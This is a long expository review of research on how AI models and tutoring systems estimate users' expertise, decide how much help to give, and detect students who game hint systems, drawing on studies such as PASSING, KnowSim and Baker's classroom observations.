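Even years of messages can give poor estimates of what people know. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models more than seven years of one company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. They compared the models' estimates of 27 people's knowledge with those people's own ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The average error ranged from 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 if the self-ratings were evenly spread. Estimates tended to be poor for people with very few messages, but above that level, having ten times as many messages did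 not clearly improve them. Part of the error comes from the method, because the models could choose only among three levels for each term. Much of the rest probably comes from the messages, which are largely greetings, scheduling and thanks.

Conversation history can also mislead, because the topics people ask about are a poor guide to what they understand. In one of Cao and Huang's examples, a method that judged users by the topics of their earlier questions overrated a chemistry user whose questions mentioned things like EPR spectroscopy, and underrated a computer science user whose questions looked like simple quiz items.

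### Tracing skills in tutoring dialogues

Conversation is much easier to score when the system asks the questions. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (Scarlatos, Baker and Lan, 2024) applied knowledge tracing to mathematics tutoring by chat, treating each tutor message that set a task as an exercise and the student's reply as the answer.

GPT-4o read each whole dialogue, summarised each exchange, and labelled the student's reply right, wrong or not applicable (for example, when the tutor was only offering encouragement). It also labelled the skills in each exchange using the Common Core standards, a widely adopted American list of what school students should learn in mathematics. It did this in three passes, narrowing the list from 11 broad domains to smaller clusters and then to individual standards. A typical exchange involved about two skills.

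The researchers then fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read the dialogue so far and estimate the probability that the student had mastered each skill the next task needed. They averaged these probabilities to predict the chance of a correct reply. In one dialogue, the tutor asks for a point on a line segment that is three times as far from one end as from the other, and starts by asking what information matters. The estimates average 0.53, and the student correctly works out the segment's length. The tutor then asks how to use that length to find the point. The average drops to 0.33, and the student wrongly divides the length by three instead of four. The student had made no mistakes before this, so the drop must have come from the new question. A classic tracer uses only skill labels and past results, so its estimate could not have changed in response to the question's wording.

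Three former mathematics teachers checked GPT-4o's labels for 166 exchanges. They accepted 93% of the right-or-wrong labels and gave the skill labels an average of 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4o did less well on the last reply in each dialogue, for which the dataset includes an answer key. It got 76% of these right across the full dataset. On the sample the teachers checked, it got 83% right and the teachers got 86%. Scarlatos and colleagues explain that last replies are harder because no later tutor message hints at whether the student was right. An assistant that scores each reply as the conversation happens doesn't have that later message either.

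The method reached an AUC of 0.66 on 153 chats between students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's GPT-4-based tutor, compared with 0.53 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. It reached 0.77 on MathDial, a much larger collection in which GPT-3.5 played the student. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, tested the same method on nearly 2,000 real dialogues from the Eedi mathematics platform and got 0.65, so the lower score on real students is not just a result of the small sample.

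Huang and colleagues' version estimates the student's ability and the difficulty of the tutor's question separately, and bases its prediction on the difference. It improved AUC by less than 0.01 on both datasets. Estimating the two separately is still useful, because failing a hard question should lower the ability estimate less than failing an easy one.

Little of this carries over directly to a general assistant, because almost every turn in a general conversation is the kind that already caused trouble for the tutor. Real students answered a question with another question, skipped ahead or asked for a different problem, and the method had to leave out many of these turns.

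### Repeated guesses about the same question

Cao and Huang's August 2026 paper begins with the case where an assistant has seen only one question from a user. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 academic disciplines, and 50 from ARC-MCAS, a set of school science questions. They presented each question to GPT-4o five times as if a user had asked it. GPT-4o had to rate the user's expertise at one of five levels, from novice to expert, or answer "unknown".

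This first test measured whether the five guesses agreed, not whether they were right. No real person had asked the questions, so there was no true level of expertise to compare the guesses with. The agreement score in the table is Fleiss' kappa multiplied by 100, so 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement, academic | "Unknown", academic | Agreement, school science | "Unknown", school science |
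|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a level directly | 41 | 28% | 31 | 83% |
| Reason step by step first | 28 | 26% | 70 | 90% |
| Majority vote over several guesses | 85 | 32% | 75 | 87% |
| Judge several aspects and combine them | 40 | 15% | 47 | 26% |
| Use earlier conversations (IDL) | 40 | 24% | 15 | 4% |
| Show examples first (ExpertPrompting) | 36 | 26% | 72 | 94% |

Most of the high agreement scores are misleading. Majority voting removes disagreement by design, and several methods are consistent on school science mainly because they keep returning "unknown".

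For school science, "unknown" seems to be the right answer, because a child with homework, a parent or a physics teacher checking a worksheet could all send the same question. Cao and Huang, however, treat the "unknown" answers as a failure to determine expertise. The less consistent academic results are more worrying. GPT-4o usually named a level there, but often named a different one on the next attempt. An assistant that did this without telling the user would adapt its answers partly at random.

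### Asking the user diagnostic questions

In a method called PASSING, the assistant asks the user a short question before answering. It uses the reply to fill in a form with five headings, such as what the person knows and whether they reason step by step or intuitively. If the form is incomplete, the assistant asks again, up to a fixed limit. It then estimates the user's level and writes the answer to suit.

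The assistant chooses its questions using two sets of written strategies. Thirteen concern what to ask, such as how a concept differs from a similar one or when a rule stops applying. Eight concern how to ask it, such as starting with an easier part or offering a concrete situation. A language model wrote these strategies by practising on simulated users and analysing which questions had produced useful replies. Some simulated users could refuse to answer, so the strategies also had to keep users willing to cooperate.

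Cao and Huang report an average of 1.2 questions per conversation and "nearly a threefold improvement" in accuracy, which they elsewhere give as an average gain of 288%. Both figures presumably refer to the increase relative to the starting accuracy, since accuracy roughly quadrupled, from about 20% to about 80%.

| Model and questions | Best method without asking | PASSING, simulated users | PASSING, people playing a role |
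|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, academic | 20% | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, school science | 20% | 87% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, academic | 20% | 77% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, school science | 22% | 79% | 56% |

The low starting point was inevitable because the researchers took exam questions and assigned a level to the person supposedly asking each one, so the wording contained no information about the level. With five equally common levels, any method given only the question would be right about 20% of the time. The comparison therefore shows that some evidence is better than none, but not how PASSING compares with a careful reading of what real users write, since they often include an attempt or mention a job or a deadline.

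The 80% is also hard to generalise from. GPT-4o mini played the users, with instructions to behave like someone at a given level and a list of the concepts that person did and didn't know. The list came from a map of the concepts needed to understand the answer, and PASSING worked from the same map with the difficulty labels removed. Real users' knowledge is patchier, so an expert may well lack a concept that the map marks as basic. The test questions also may not have been new. Cao and Huang describe a test set of 50 academic questions, but their detailed results cover 70, which is the number they used to develop the strategies.

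The human test offers limited reassurance because its participants acted out levels of expertise. Ten graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence each played all five levels, using a written guide and sample replies. Their performances were based on the same descriptions that defined the levels, yet PASSING's accuracy still fell in all four settings, to 56% in one.

For simulated users, 97% of estimates were within one level of the assigned one, but estimates were less accurate for experts. On academic questions, the GPT-4o version recognised only one of 14 simulated experts and placed six two or more levels too low. Experts may not be able to show their expertise in one or two short questions.

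### Over- and underestimation in real conversations

In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) studied how well an assistant's answers matched its users' expertise in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo rated each user's level of expertise from the user's messages alone. Then, from the assistant's replies alone, it rated the level of the reader they seemed to be written for. The replies were pitched above the user's rated level in 57.4% of conversations and below it in 4.2%. The two ratings matched in about 38%.

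Users tended to be less satisfied when replies were pitched below their level of expertise, although this explained only about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. The link appeared on complex tasks but not on simple ones. Palta and colleagues found that users at every level tended to be more satisfied with expert-sounding replies, but the logs don't show whether they understood the replies.

No user in this work took a test or rated an answer, although other researchers cite it as a user study. A language model estimated both expertise and satisfaction. The instructions for rating users describe a beginner as someone who may ask basic or introductory questions, so the model could easily mistake an expert with a simple question for a beginner. Creative writing made up 27% of the conversations, and it is hard to judge expertise from a request for a poem. A thorough reply may also seem meant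 for a knowledgeable reader even if it wasn't. The 57.4% therefore probably includes many replies that suited their readers.

Three of the researchers checked a sample of 150 conversations by hand, using three levels of expertise because they found five very hard to tell apart. They agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. If people reading the full conversation struggle to distinguish five levels, an assistant has little reason to record a user's expertise on a five-level scale.

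### Inferring, asking or being told

The best published result for inferring expertise without asking users still relies on their own ratings. Park and colleagues collected 1,270 queries from 40 students, who rated their expertise on each query from 1 to 5. Their system, which uses typing rhythm as well as wording, had an average error of 0.40 levels, compared with at least 1.16 for earlier methods. But the students rated themselves novices on half of the queries, so answering "novice" every time would have given an error of only 0.95. The new system also had ten of each person's queries with that person's ratings. With those examples and no typing data, its error was 0.49, so most of the improvement seems to come from the ten ratings.

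Suppose someone asks why large-aperture telescopes can see fainter objects, an example from Cao and Huang. An assistant that estimates the user's expertise without asking has only one technical term as evidence, and either an amateur astronomer or a pupil copying out homework could have written it. Guessing takes none of the user's time, but if the guess is wrong, the user gets an unsuitable answer without knowing why. The user also can't correct the estimate, which may exist only inside the network, where researchers need special probes to read it.

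PASSING asks this user what light-gathering power is and how it differs from magnification. The user says they thought a bigger aperture was mainly for zooming in. PASSING then asks how they would collect more rainwater, and the user suggests a wider opening. PASSING rates the user an advanced beginner and explains that the light collected depends on the aperture's area, so doubling the diameter collects about four times as much.

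That exchange uncovered a misconception, which neither of the alternatives would have done, but it took two extra rounds to reach an answer of a few sentences. The assistant could have given the same explanation immediately and added that brightness and magnification are different. The students playing users rated these conversations about 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with about 3.4 for a system that didn't ask, but none of them needed the answer.

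A user who can state a level might choose "beginner in astronomy". This takes seconds, and the user can see and change it. It would not have uncovered the confusion about zoom, because people can't report a misconception they don't know they have. Self-ratings are also unreliable. In the shopping study, they matched the test scores only weakly. Self-described novices found the right product more often than self-described experts, 44% to 36%, which Kostric and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. The weak match with the test is the sounder finding, because the gap between novices and experts could easily be chance with 515 people spread over categories of very different difficulty.

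Still, people who state their level are also asking for an explanation at that level, whatever they would score on a test. An assistant should follow that request when choosing its words, but be much more careful about treating the stated level as proof of what they know.

*RPKT* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which the user marks individual concepts as known or unknown. For a question about backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, the system lists four prerequisites. If the user marks one of them, gradient descent, as unknown, the system lists two more, derivatives and cost functions. Marking concepts is more precise than giving one overall level and takes less work than writing an answer. But with up to four prerequisites per concept and three layers, a complete beginner could face as many as 84 choices. The telescope user would probably have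 marked "aperture" as known. The paper demonstrates the system but does not test it on learners.

Whether an assistant should ask about a user's expertise depends on what a wrong estimate would change. The telescope question needs no estimate because one explanation suits nearly everyone. Asking is worth the interruption when the right answer for a novice would be wrong or dangerous for an expert, or the reverse, as with instructions for rewiring a fuse box. Even then, asking about the job is usually better than asking about the person's general level.

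### Keeping an estimate over time

A tutor keeps a separate estimate for each skill on a list. An assistant has no such list, but it can still keep a separate estimate for each subject, so that a user's knowledge of Python doesn't affect its answers about pensions. To do this it has to recognise the subject, and it will sometimes count evidence towards the wrong one. The product-support tool in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* matched queries to the right product area 82% of the time, judged against imperfect labels.

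A tutor also stores a probability, which a label like "beginner" omits. An assistant should keep the probability and a record of how much evidence supports it, and "unknown" should be an acceptable result. PASSING never returned "unknown" after its questions, which Cao and Huang count as a success, but "unknown" would sometimes be the right result after one or two replies from a real person.

Old evidence should also count for less. Adding forgetting to Bayesian knowledge tracing greatly improved its predictions, and an assistant's estimates should also fade because people learn between conversations, where the assistant can't observe them. A simple method is to move an old estimate back towards the starting value for that subject. If the starting value is 0.30 and a user reached 0.90 for spreadsheet formulas, halving the distance each year gives 0.60 after one year and 0.45 after two. The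 same rule raises estimates below the starting value, so a user who struggled with spreadsheets two years ago isn't permanently treated as a beginner.

Even systems built for teaching rarely adapt to an explicit estimate of what the learner knows. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Only 20 explicitly modelled what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the result to change what the tutor did next.

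## Deciding how much help to give

Even a perfect estimate of what someone knows would not determine how much to tell them. Students who get the answer immediately skip the effort that produces learning, but without any help they may flounder and give up. Koedinger and Aleven called this tradeoff the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes it as central to arguments about schooling, in which advocates of direct instruction and drill oppose advocates of discovery. It takes neither side, because the best amount of help depends on the lesson's goal and what the student already knows in relation to it.

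### When full explanations stop helping

A worked example is a problem with its whole solution written out. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) gave apprentices in mechanical trades either a series of worked examples to study or problems to solve. Inexperienced apprentices did better on later tests if they had studied the examples, and they reported less mental effort. As apprentices gained experience, the examples became redundant and solving problems worked better.

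Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Likourezos and Kalyuga explain it through schemas, which are remembered patterns for solving a type of problem. An example gives novices a schema they lack. Experienced learners already have one, so reading someone else's solution takes attention they could have used for practice. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* adds that motivation may also play a part, because extra support helps a novice feel competent but may make an expert feel less autonomous. A meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff and colleagues drew on 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants.

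All of this evidence is about learning. The apprentices' scores came from tests they took afterwards, so the experiment does not show that a complete solution harms an expert who only wants to get the machine running again.

### Offering hints before students ask

Most tutors give hints on request, but some students ask without trying and others never ask. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes a tutor that predicts when a student is about to get stuck (a prediction called HelpNeed) and offers a hint without being asked.

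Deep Thought, the tutor used by Maniktala and colleagues, teaches formal logic. A student starts with a few given statements and applies rules to derive new ones until the conclusion appears. The tutor rejects invalid steps, but a valid step may not bring the student closer to the conclusion, so marking steps right or wrong does not reveal who is stuck. The researchers instead classify each step by how long it took and whether it led towards a short proof.

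A step counts as slow if it takes longer than three-quarters of earlier students' steps on the same problem. The cutoff is 2.95 minutes for one easy problem and 5.48 minutes for a hard one.

Measuring efficiency is harder. The program collects every partial proof that earlier students produced and gives each one a value. A finished proof is worth 100 if it is the shortest, 80 if its length is the median, and proportionally more or less for other lengths. In one problem, proofs of four, five and eight steps are worth 100, 95 and 80. The value of an unfinished proof depends on where earlier students went next:

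value = reward + discount × sum of (share of students who moved to each next state × value of that state)

Each unfinished state has a small negative reward, so longer routes are worth less, and the discount gives distant outcomes less weight. A step is efficient if it leaves the student in a state worth at least as much as the problem's starting state. The tutor then decides which steps needed help as follows.

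| | Efficient step | Inefficient step |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | No help needed | No help for a single one, which may be a reasonable guess, but help from the second in a row |
| Slow | No help needed | Help needed |

By this definition, students in earlier data needed help on about 25% of steps. Students who needed help on a larger share of steps tended to write longer proofs on the final test. The correlation between that share and the score for short proofs was −0.36.

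The classification is made after a step is finished, but a hint is most useful at the start of one. Maniktala and colleagues therefore trained two predictors on records from 437 students. The tutor uses the first for partial proofs that earlier students have reached, and this predictor relies almost entirely on the values described above. The second is for new partial proofs and relies on more general signs, chiefly time spent on the problem and the number of clicks and wrongly applied rules.

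Both predictors caught about 90% of the steps where students needed help, but their AUC was 0.83 for familiar proofs and 0.62 for new ones. The predictor for new proofs presumably catches so many by also flagging a lot of students who are doing fine. Nearly every conversation with a general assistant is new in this sense, whereas Deep Thought had records of 72,560 partial proofs from 796 students.

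### Did the early hints work?

Maniktala and colleagues tested the predictor in an undergraduate mathematics course in autumn 2019, where Deep Thought was a homework assignment. Of 123 students, 111 finished, with 66 in the group that had early hints and 45 in the group that did not. Students in both groups could also request hints during training. An early hint showed a statement worth deriving next, but the student still had to work out which rule and earlier statements would produce it.

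On a final test without hints, the students who had received early hints took an average of 18 minutes and the others took 29, an effect size of 0.8. The early-hint group also wrote shorter proofs, scoring 0.71 against 0.59 on a scale where 1 is best. The evidence for shorter proofs is weaker, because the reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, and the result would not have met the usual 0.05 cutoff in a two-sided test. Both groups applied rules with about the same accuracy.

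The early-hint group also received far more help, an average of 34 hints each compared with 14, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Maniktala and colleagues tried to separate them using students from earlier semesters who had received frequent hints at random moments. Among those students, the ones who received more unrequested hints tended to take longer on the final test (a correlation of 0.49), while the early-hint group showed no clear relationship. That makes timing a plausible explanation. But students who take more steps have more chances to receive a random hint, so some of the correlation may exist because struggling students received more hints. A group receiving the same number of hints at random times in the same semester would have been a better test.

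Students with early hints made fewer hint requests within 17 seconds of starting a step, averaging 6 each compared with 15 in the other group. Maniktala and colleagues interpret this as less gaming of the system, but the tutor may also have already given a hint on many of the steps where those students would have asked. The counts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Only the fastest quarter of requests should fall within 17 seconds, yet students in the two groups received just 6 and 14 requested hints each in total. The time students worked before asking is easier to interpret. The median was 44 seconds in the early-hint group and 21 in the other.

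Early hints seem to have helped students who were wandering off course, but not those who were thinking hard and getting nowhere. Runs of quick, inefficient steps fell from 25 per student to 16, while slow, inefficient steps stayed at about 12 or 13.

Maniktala and colleagues cite an experiment by Ueno and Miyazawa in which students using a programming tutor learned most from hints that brought their predicted chance of success to about 50%. This rule for how strong a hint should be is hard for an assistant to apply, because it can rarely predict reliably how each possible hint would change a particular user's chances.

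### Three answer styles and 705 conversations

The most detailed evidence on help in open conversation comes from *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It collected 705 sessions in which people tried to understand a competition mathematics problem or a question from a professional field such as education or psychology. A ten-question test classed participants as novice, intermediate or advanced. Each person completed three sessions under different conditions and rated each one from 1 to 10. Mathematics participants also took a test before and after each session.

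Two of the four groups of participants compared styles of answer, using the same model throughout:

- The adaptive assistant judged the user's level again after every message. It gave novices one concept in three or four sentences, intermediate users one step of reasoning, and advanced users slightly more.
- The comprehensive assistant answered in full and added background and related ideas, in up to ten sentences.
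- The Socratic assistant asked one question about the reasoning or gave one short hint, in at most three sentences.

Besides matching the user's level, the adaptive assistant had instructions never to give a numbered walkthrough, even on request, or a complete answer to someone who had already made good progress. A user who disliked the assistant might therefore have objected to these limits on help rather than to how it matched their level.

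The other two groups compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all with the same simple tutoring instructions. Lee and colleagues report the human results by knowledge level but not by answer style, so the study does not show whether people learned most from adaptive, comprehensive or Socratic answers, or which they preferred. The table gives the averages for the groups that used the three styles.

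| | Novice | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: learning gain | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics: explanations fitted my level | 3.35 | 4.82 | 5.87 |
| Mathematics: too much information at once | 3.87 | 3.88 | 3.21 |
| Mathematics: overall quality | 4.15 | 5.26 | 6.05 |
| Professional questions: explanations fitted my level | 5.73 | 5.69 | 5.78 |
| Professional questions: too much information at once | 2.70 | 1.07 | 2.32 |
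| Professional questions: overall quality | 6.03 | 5.96 | 5.78 |

A learning gain of 0.12 means the score rose by 12% of the improvement still possible after the first test. That is a small gain for conversations in which novices averaged 13 exchanges. Novices also rated the mathematics sessions poorly, whereas on professional questions, users at all three knowledge levels gave almost the same ratings for fit and quality. Knowledge level may matter more when each idea depends on the one before.

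Novices who worked on mathematics with the simple instructions rated quality higher, at 5.83, but their average gain was only 0.02. This compares different people, and individual gains varied enormously, so the difference in learning could be chance. But across all the mathematics participants, people who gave higher quality ratings also tended to learn slightly less (a correlation of −0.27). An assistant that adjusted its help to maximise satisfaction could easily teach people less.

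### What the simulated users could absorb

Lee and colleagues also built KnowSim, a simulator for testing assistants without recruiting people. A language model breaks a question into about 10 to 30 ideas and records which ones depend on which. The simulated user has one of four levels of understanding for each idea, from being unaware of it to knowing it well. At the start, novices know 10% of the ideas well and are unaware of half, while advanced users know 80% well and have at least heard of the rest.

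After each reply, a language model judges which ideas the assistant explained properly. A good explanation moves the user up one level on that idea, provided they understand its prerequisites. Covering too much at once slows this progress. If a reply's load L exceeds the user's capacity C, the simulator multiplies the progress by

1 ÷ [1 + ((L − C) ÷ C)²]

A user therefore makes 80% of the normal progress when a reply carries 1.5 times the load they can handle, and 50% when it carries twice that load.

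Lee and colleagues ran nine models through the simulator and classified 214,642 explanations of individual ideas. Of the explanations given to novices, 65% were wasted because the user couldn't yet absorb them. The user lacked the prerequisites for 37%, and another 28% came in overloaded replies. Only 11% moved the novice forward. For advanced users, 89% repeated something they already knew well and 3% moved them forward.

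These percentages depend heavily on the starting assumptions. An advanced simulated user already knows four-fifths of the ideas, so if an assistant explained every idea equally, 80% of its explanations would be redundant from the first reply. The direction of the effect is believable and resembles expertise reversal, but nobody has measured 65% or 89% in real people.

However, DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most of any model, even though it overloaded them more than almost any other. Gemini 3.1 Pro overloaded them least but taught them less. Under the simulator's rules, then, a long answer can teach more than a careful short one even if most of its content is wasted.

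Lee and colleagues tested the simulator on pairs of conditions where people's ratings or performance clearly differed, checking whether it favoured the same condition as people did. It did in 73% of comparisons for mathematics and 74% for professional questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. For novices, it agreed in all 13 mathematics comparisons and 10 of 12 on professional questions. For intermediate mathematics users, it agreed in exactly 50%, no better than chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who know more judge a conversation by things other than how much they learn. The same people and conditions appear in several comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

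KnowSim is a reasonable way to find assistants that overwhelm beginners, but it is a poor substitute for asking intermediate users, who probably make up a large share of any assistant's users.

### Personalised help under time pressure

In November 2025, *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* reported an experiment in which employees who used a customer-data product answered two sets of eight certification questions, with ten minutes for each set. They used a standard version of the company's AI assistant for one set and a personalised version for the other. The personalised version gave novices plainer language, more detail and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short answers with more jargon. The researchers set each person's level in advance from their job and experience, so the experiment tested the adaptation without errors from the assistant guessing their expertise.

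Three of the 16 participants were experts who never used the assistant, which left five novices, four intermediates and four experts. On questions where they used it, novices' scores rose from 49% to 56% with personalisation and experts' from 68% to 74%, while intermediates' fell from 56% to 51%. With eight questions in a set, each change amounts to fewer than three answers across a whole group, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of personalisation.

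Participants' accounts of how they used the replies are more informative. They said the standard assistant gave them the answer directly in 47% of cases, and that they worked it out from the reply in 18%. With the personalised assistant, the figures were 23% and 35%. The researchers see this as a possible sign of deeper thinking. But guessing also rose, from 35% to 42%, and participants reported slightly more mental effort and frustration. In a timed exam, having to work out the answer from a long explanation may just mean that the assistant was less helpful.

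Four of the novices later compared pairs of replies to their own questions without a time limit. They now preferred the personalised reply about 80% of the time, and they liked the examples and the explanations of why an answer was right. The evidence is thin, because each person judged replies to only three or four questions, and the replies were ones where the assistant had been helpful. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the novices had the same expertise as before but more time to read.

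The same experiment shows how automatic adaptation could have gone wrong. Novices often copied the wording of the exam questions, so their messages were longer than experts' (20 words on average, compared with 11) and contained more jargon. An assistant that judged expertise from message length and jargon would have given the novices the short, technical replies meant for experts.

### Learning or finishing

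The tutoring evidence offers little reason to hold anything back from people who want to finish a task, so the user's purpose has to come before their competence. A workable procedure might go like this:

1. Look for signs of the user's purpose. A deadline or a pasted work document suggests finishing, and a mention of an exam or a request to check an attempt suggests learning. If the signs conflict and the answer would be very different, ask.
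2. If the user wants to finish, give the complete result first, then what they need to use and check it. Their competence should affect the wording and the warnings, but not whether they get the whole answer.
3. If the user wants to learn, choose the help by what they know about this particular problem. Someone new to it needs a worked example in small pieces. Someone with partial knowledge needs the next step, and an expert needs only the missing point.
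4. Adjust after each reply. Two failed attempts in a row, or a long struggle without progress, call for more help, and a correct unaided step calls for less.

When an assistant can't tell whether a user wants to learn or to finish a task, it is safer to assume they want to finish. Someone with a deadline who gets a guiding question instead of an answer may lose an afternoon, while a learner who sees the answer too early loses only one exercise and can ask for another.

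Suppose two people ask why their spreadsheet formula works in the first row but gives errors further down. Both have written =VLOOKUP(A2,D2:E50,2,FALSE), which looks up A2 in a price list, and copied it down the column. The range D2:E50 shifts down with the formula, one row at a time, so products at the top of the list drop out of the search.

Suppose a user runs a small shop, has to send invoices within the hour, and needs a spreadsheet formula to look up prices. In its first reply, the assistant should give her =VLOOKUP(A2,$D$2:$E$50,2,FALSE), tell her to paste it into the first row and copy it down, and suggest checking one price she knows. It only needs one sentence of explanation, saying that the dollar signs keep the price list reference fixed. If she is a beginner, the assistant should also say which cell to click, but it can skip that if she is an accountant.

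The other is taking a spreadsheet course and says he wants to understand the mistake. He can already write simple formulas, so the assistant might ask him to compare the range in row 2 with the one in row 10. If he notices that D2:E50 has become D10:E58, he has found the cause himself and only needs to learn what the dollar signs do. If he still can't see the change after comparing them twice, the assistant should show him a complete example with a simpler formula, then let him repair his own. If he writes back that the assignment is due in ten minutes, the assistant should give him the formula, because he now wants to finish.

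## Detecting when people use help to avoid thinking

The student with the broken spreadsheet formula said he wanted to understand it. Most people don't state their purpose, and some who are supposed to be learning go straight for the answer. Tutoring researchers have looked for this behavior in their logs since at least 2000, when Aleven and Koedinger published *Limitations of Student Control*, a study of how students used hints in a Cognitive Tutor for geometry. Students spent less than a second on 68% of the hint levels before the last one, too little time to read a sentence, because they were clicking through to the bottom-out hint.

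Other students avoided help they needed. Ido Roll, who studied how 10th and 11th graders used the help button in mathematics tutors, told Education Week (2011) that after one error, about 25% of students ask for help and 75% try again. The pattern was the same after five or six errors in a row, when a student almost certainly needs a hint. Researchers call this help avoidance, but a student who keeps entering new answers may instead be gaming the system by guessing, and the two behaviors look much the same in the log.

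### What the 72% counts

Estimates of how often people use help to avoid thinking vary enormously, mainly because researchers count different things. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known figure of 72% as the share of help-seeking in tutoring systems that is "unproductive gaming". The figure comes from *Toward Tutoring Help Seeking* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2004), which measured something broader. The researchers used a 57-rule model of help-seeking to judge what students did in the tutor, and it classed 72% of all their actions as unproductive. Those actions included attempts at answers as well as requests for hints, and the paper stresses that students often avoided help they probably needed, which is nearly the opposite of gaming. The figure may also be high simply because the model is strict.

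| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 72% of actions | Anything the 57-rule model judged unproductive, including help avoidance |
| 36% of actions | Hint abuse, with every click counted separately |
| 14% of actions | Hint abuse, with a run of rapid clicks counted as one action |
| 3% of observed time | Gaming that observers saw in a classroom |

The two middle rows come from LearnLab's *Help abuse* and cover the same students in one unit of the geometry tutor. A student who clicks through five hints in three seconds has made one decision, so the 14% figure better reflects how often students chose to skip the hints.

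### The 2004 classroom study

These counts don't show whether skipping hints does harm. Baker and colleagues examined that question in the scatterplot lesson, with 70 students in five classes. Two observers, working in separate classrooms, watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order set beforehand. They watched from the corner of the eye while appearing to look at someone else, so that students wouldn't change their behaviour. Each time, they recorded the first behaviour they saw: working, talking about the work, chatting about something else, doing something else alone, doing nothing, or gaming. Gaming meant several rapid wrong answers or help requests within the 20 seconds. The observers made 563 observations, about eight per student.

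Gaming took up 3% of the observed time, and the observers saw 17 students do it at least once. Off-task chat took up 11%. But the more often students gamed, the lower they tended to score on the test after the lesson, with a correlation of −0.38. For chat, the correlation was −0.19 and could have been chance. Lost working time alone doesn't seem to explain gaming's stronger link to low scores, because students spent more time chatting.

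Low prior knowledge could explain both the gaming and the poor test results, even if gaming itself made no difference. This objection is serious because the eight students who gamed most had all scored 17% or less on the test before the lesson. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with the 24 students who had started equally low but whom nobody saw gaming.

| | Students | Test before | Test after |
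|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, low starting score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never seen gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The gap between 44% and 68% is large, but with only eight students in one group, it was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The evidence from all the students is somewhat stronger. Gaming still had a correlation of −0.34 with the final score after the researchers controlled for the earlier test and general academic achievement.

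The group that "gamed most" is also less distinct than it sounds. Three percent of 563 observations is about 17, and 17 students ever gamed, so observers must have seen nearly all of them game just once. The cutoff for the top group was 10% of a student's observations, so a single sighting could put a student above or below it depending on how many times an observer had looked. Such rough measurement usually weakens a real relationship, which makes the overall correlation more impressive, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about eight particular students.

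A later study got closer to ruling out the rival explanation by comparing students with themselves. According to EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015), the study covered 38 students using the geometry tutor and more than 6,000 steps on which they had made an error and had a chance to improve. It found that requesting hints too quickly went with poorer learning whether the tutor rated the student's skill on that step as high, medium or low. Because each student was compared with themselves, a general lack of ability or diligence can't explain the result. A temporary state still could, since a student who is tired or completely lost may both click through the hints and learn little.

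So hint abuse probably harms people who are trying to learn, though none of these studies could randomly assign students to game the system. The size of the harm is much less certain.

### Why students do it

The 2004 study offers evidence against boredom as the cause of gaming. The eight students who gamed most spent 15% of their time on other off-task behaviour, compared with 14% for students who never gamed. Baker and colleagues proposed two other explanations. Some students may care more about finishing or looking successful than about learning. Others may have decided that they are no good at the subject, and game on exactly the steps they find hardest. The second could explain why so little gaming might do so much damage.

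Some evidence suggests that students' goals affect how they use help. *University students achievement goals and help seeking strategies* found that students who mainly wanted to avoid doing worse than others were more likely to go directly to the solution. Students who worried about failing to master the material were less likely to do that, but more likely to click through the hints. Students who seem equally impatient may therefore have different concerns.

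Alternatively, students may know how to use hints but prefer not to. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* borrows an idea from economics, that people often choose a small reward now over a larger one later. Students can get a correct answer immediately, while the benefit of reading three hints is distant and uncertain. Baker's classroom observations in *Gaming the System* fit this explanation. When a teacher tells a student to stop gaming, the student usually stops and then resumes as soon as the teacher walks away.

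Bad software is also responsible for much of the gaming. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming. That was more than five times as much as students' own traits, such as interest in mathematics, accounted for. It is sensible for students to click past the first two hints in a sequence if those hints are always useless.

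Zhang and colleagues also tested the common assumption that students who game have stopped thinking. They asked ten university students to think aloud while using a chemistry tutor, then divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each. Students averaged 105 words in the 39 clips that coders marked as gaming and 74 in the others. After the researchers adjusted for how talkative each student was, the difference was about 18%. While gaming, students were more likely to take in information from the tutor (46% of clips, compared with 24% of the rest) but less likely to plan what to do next.

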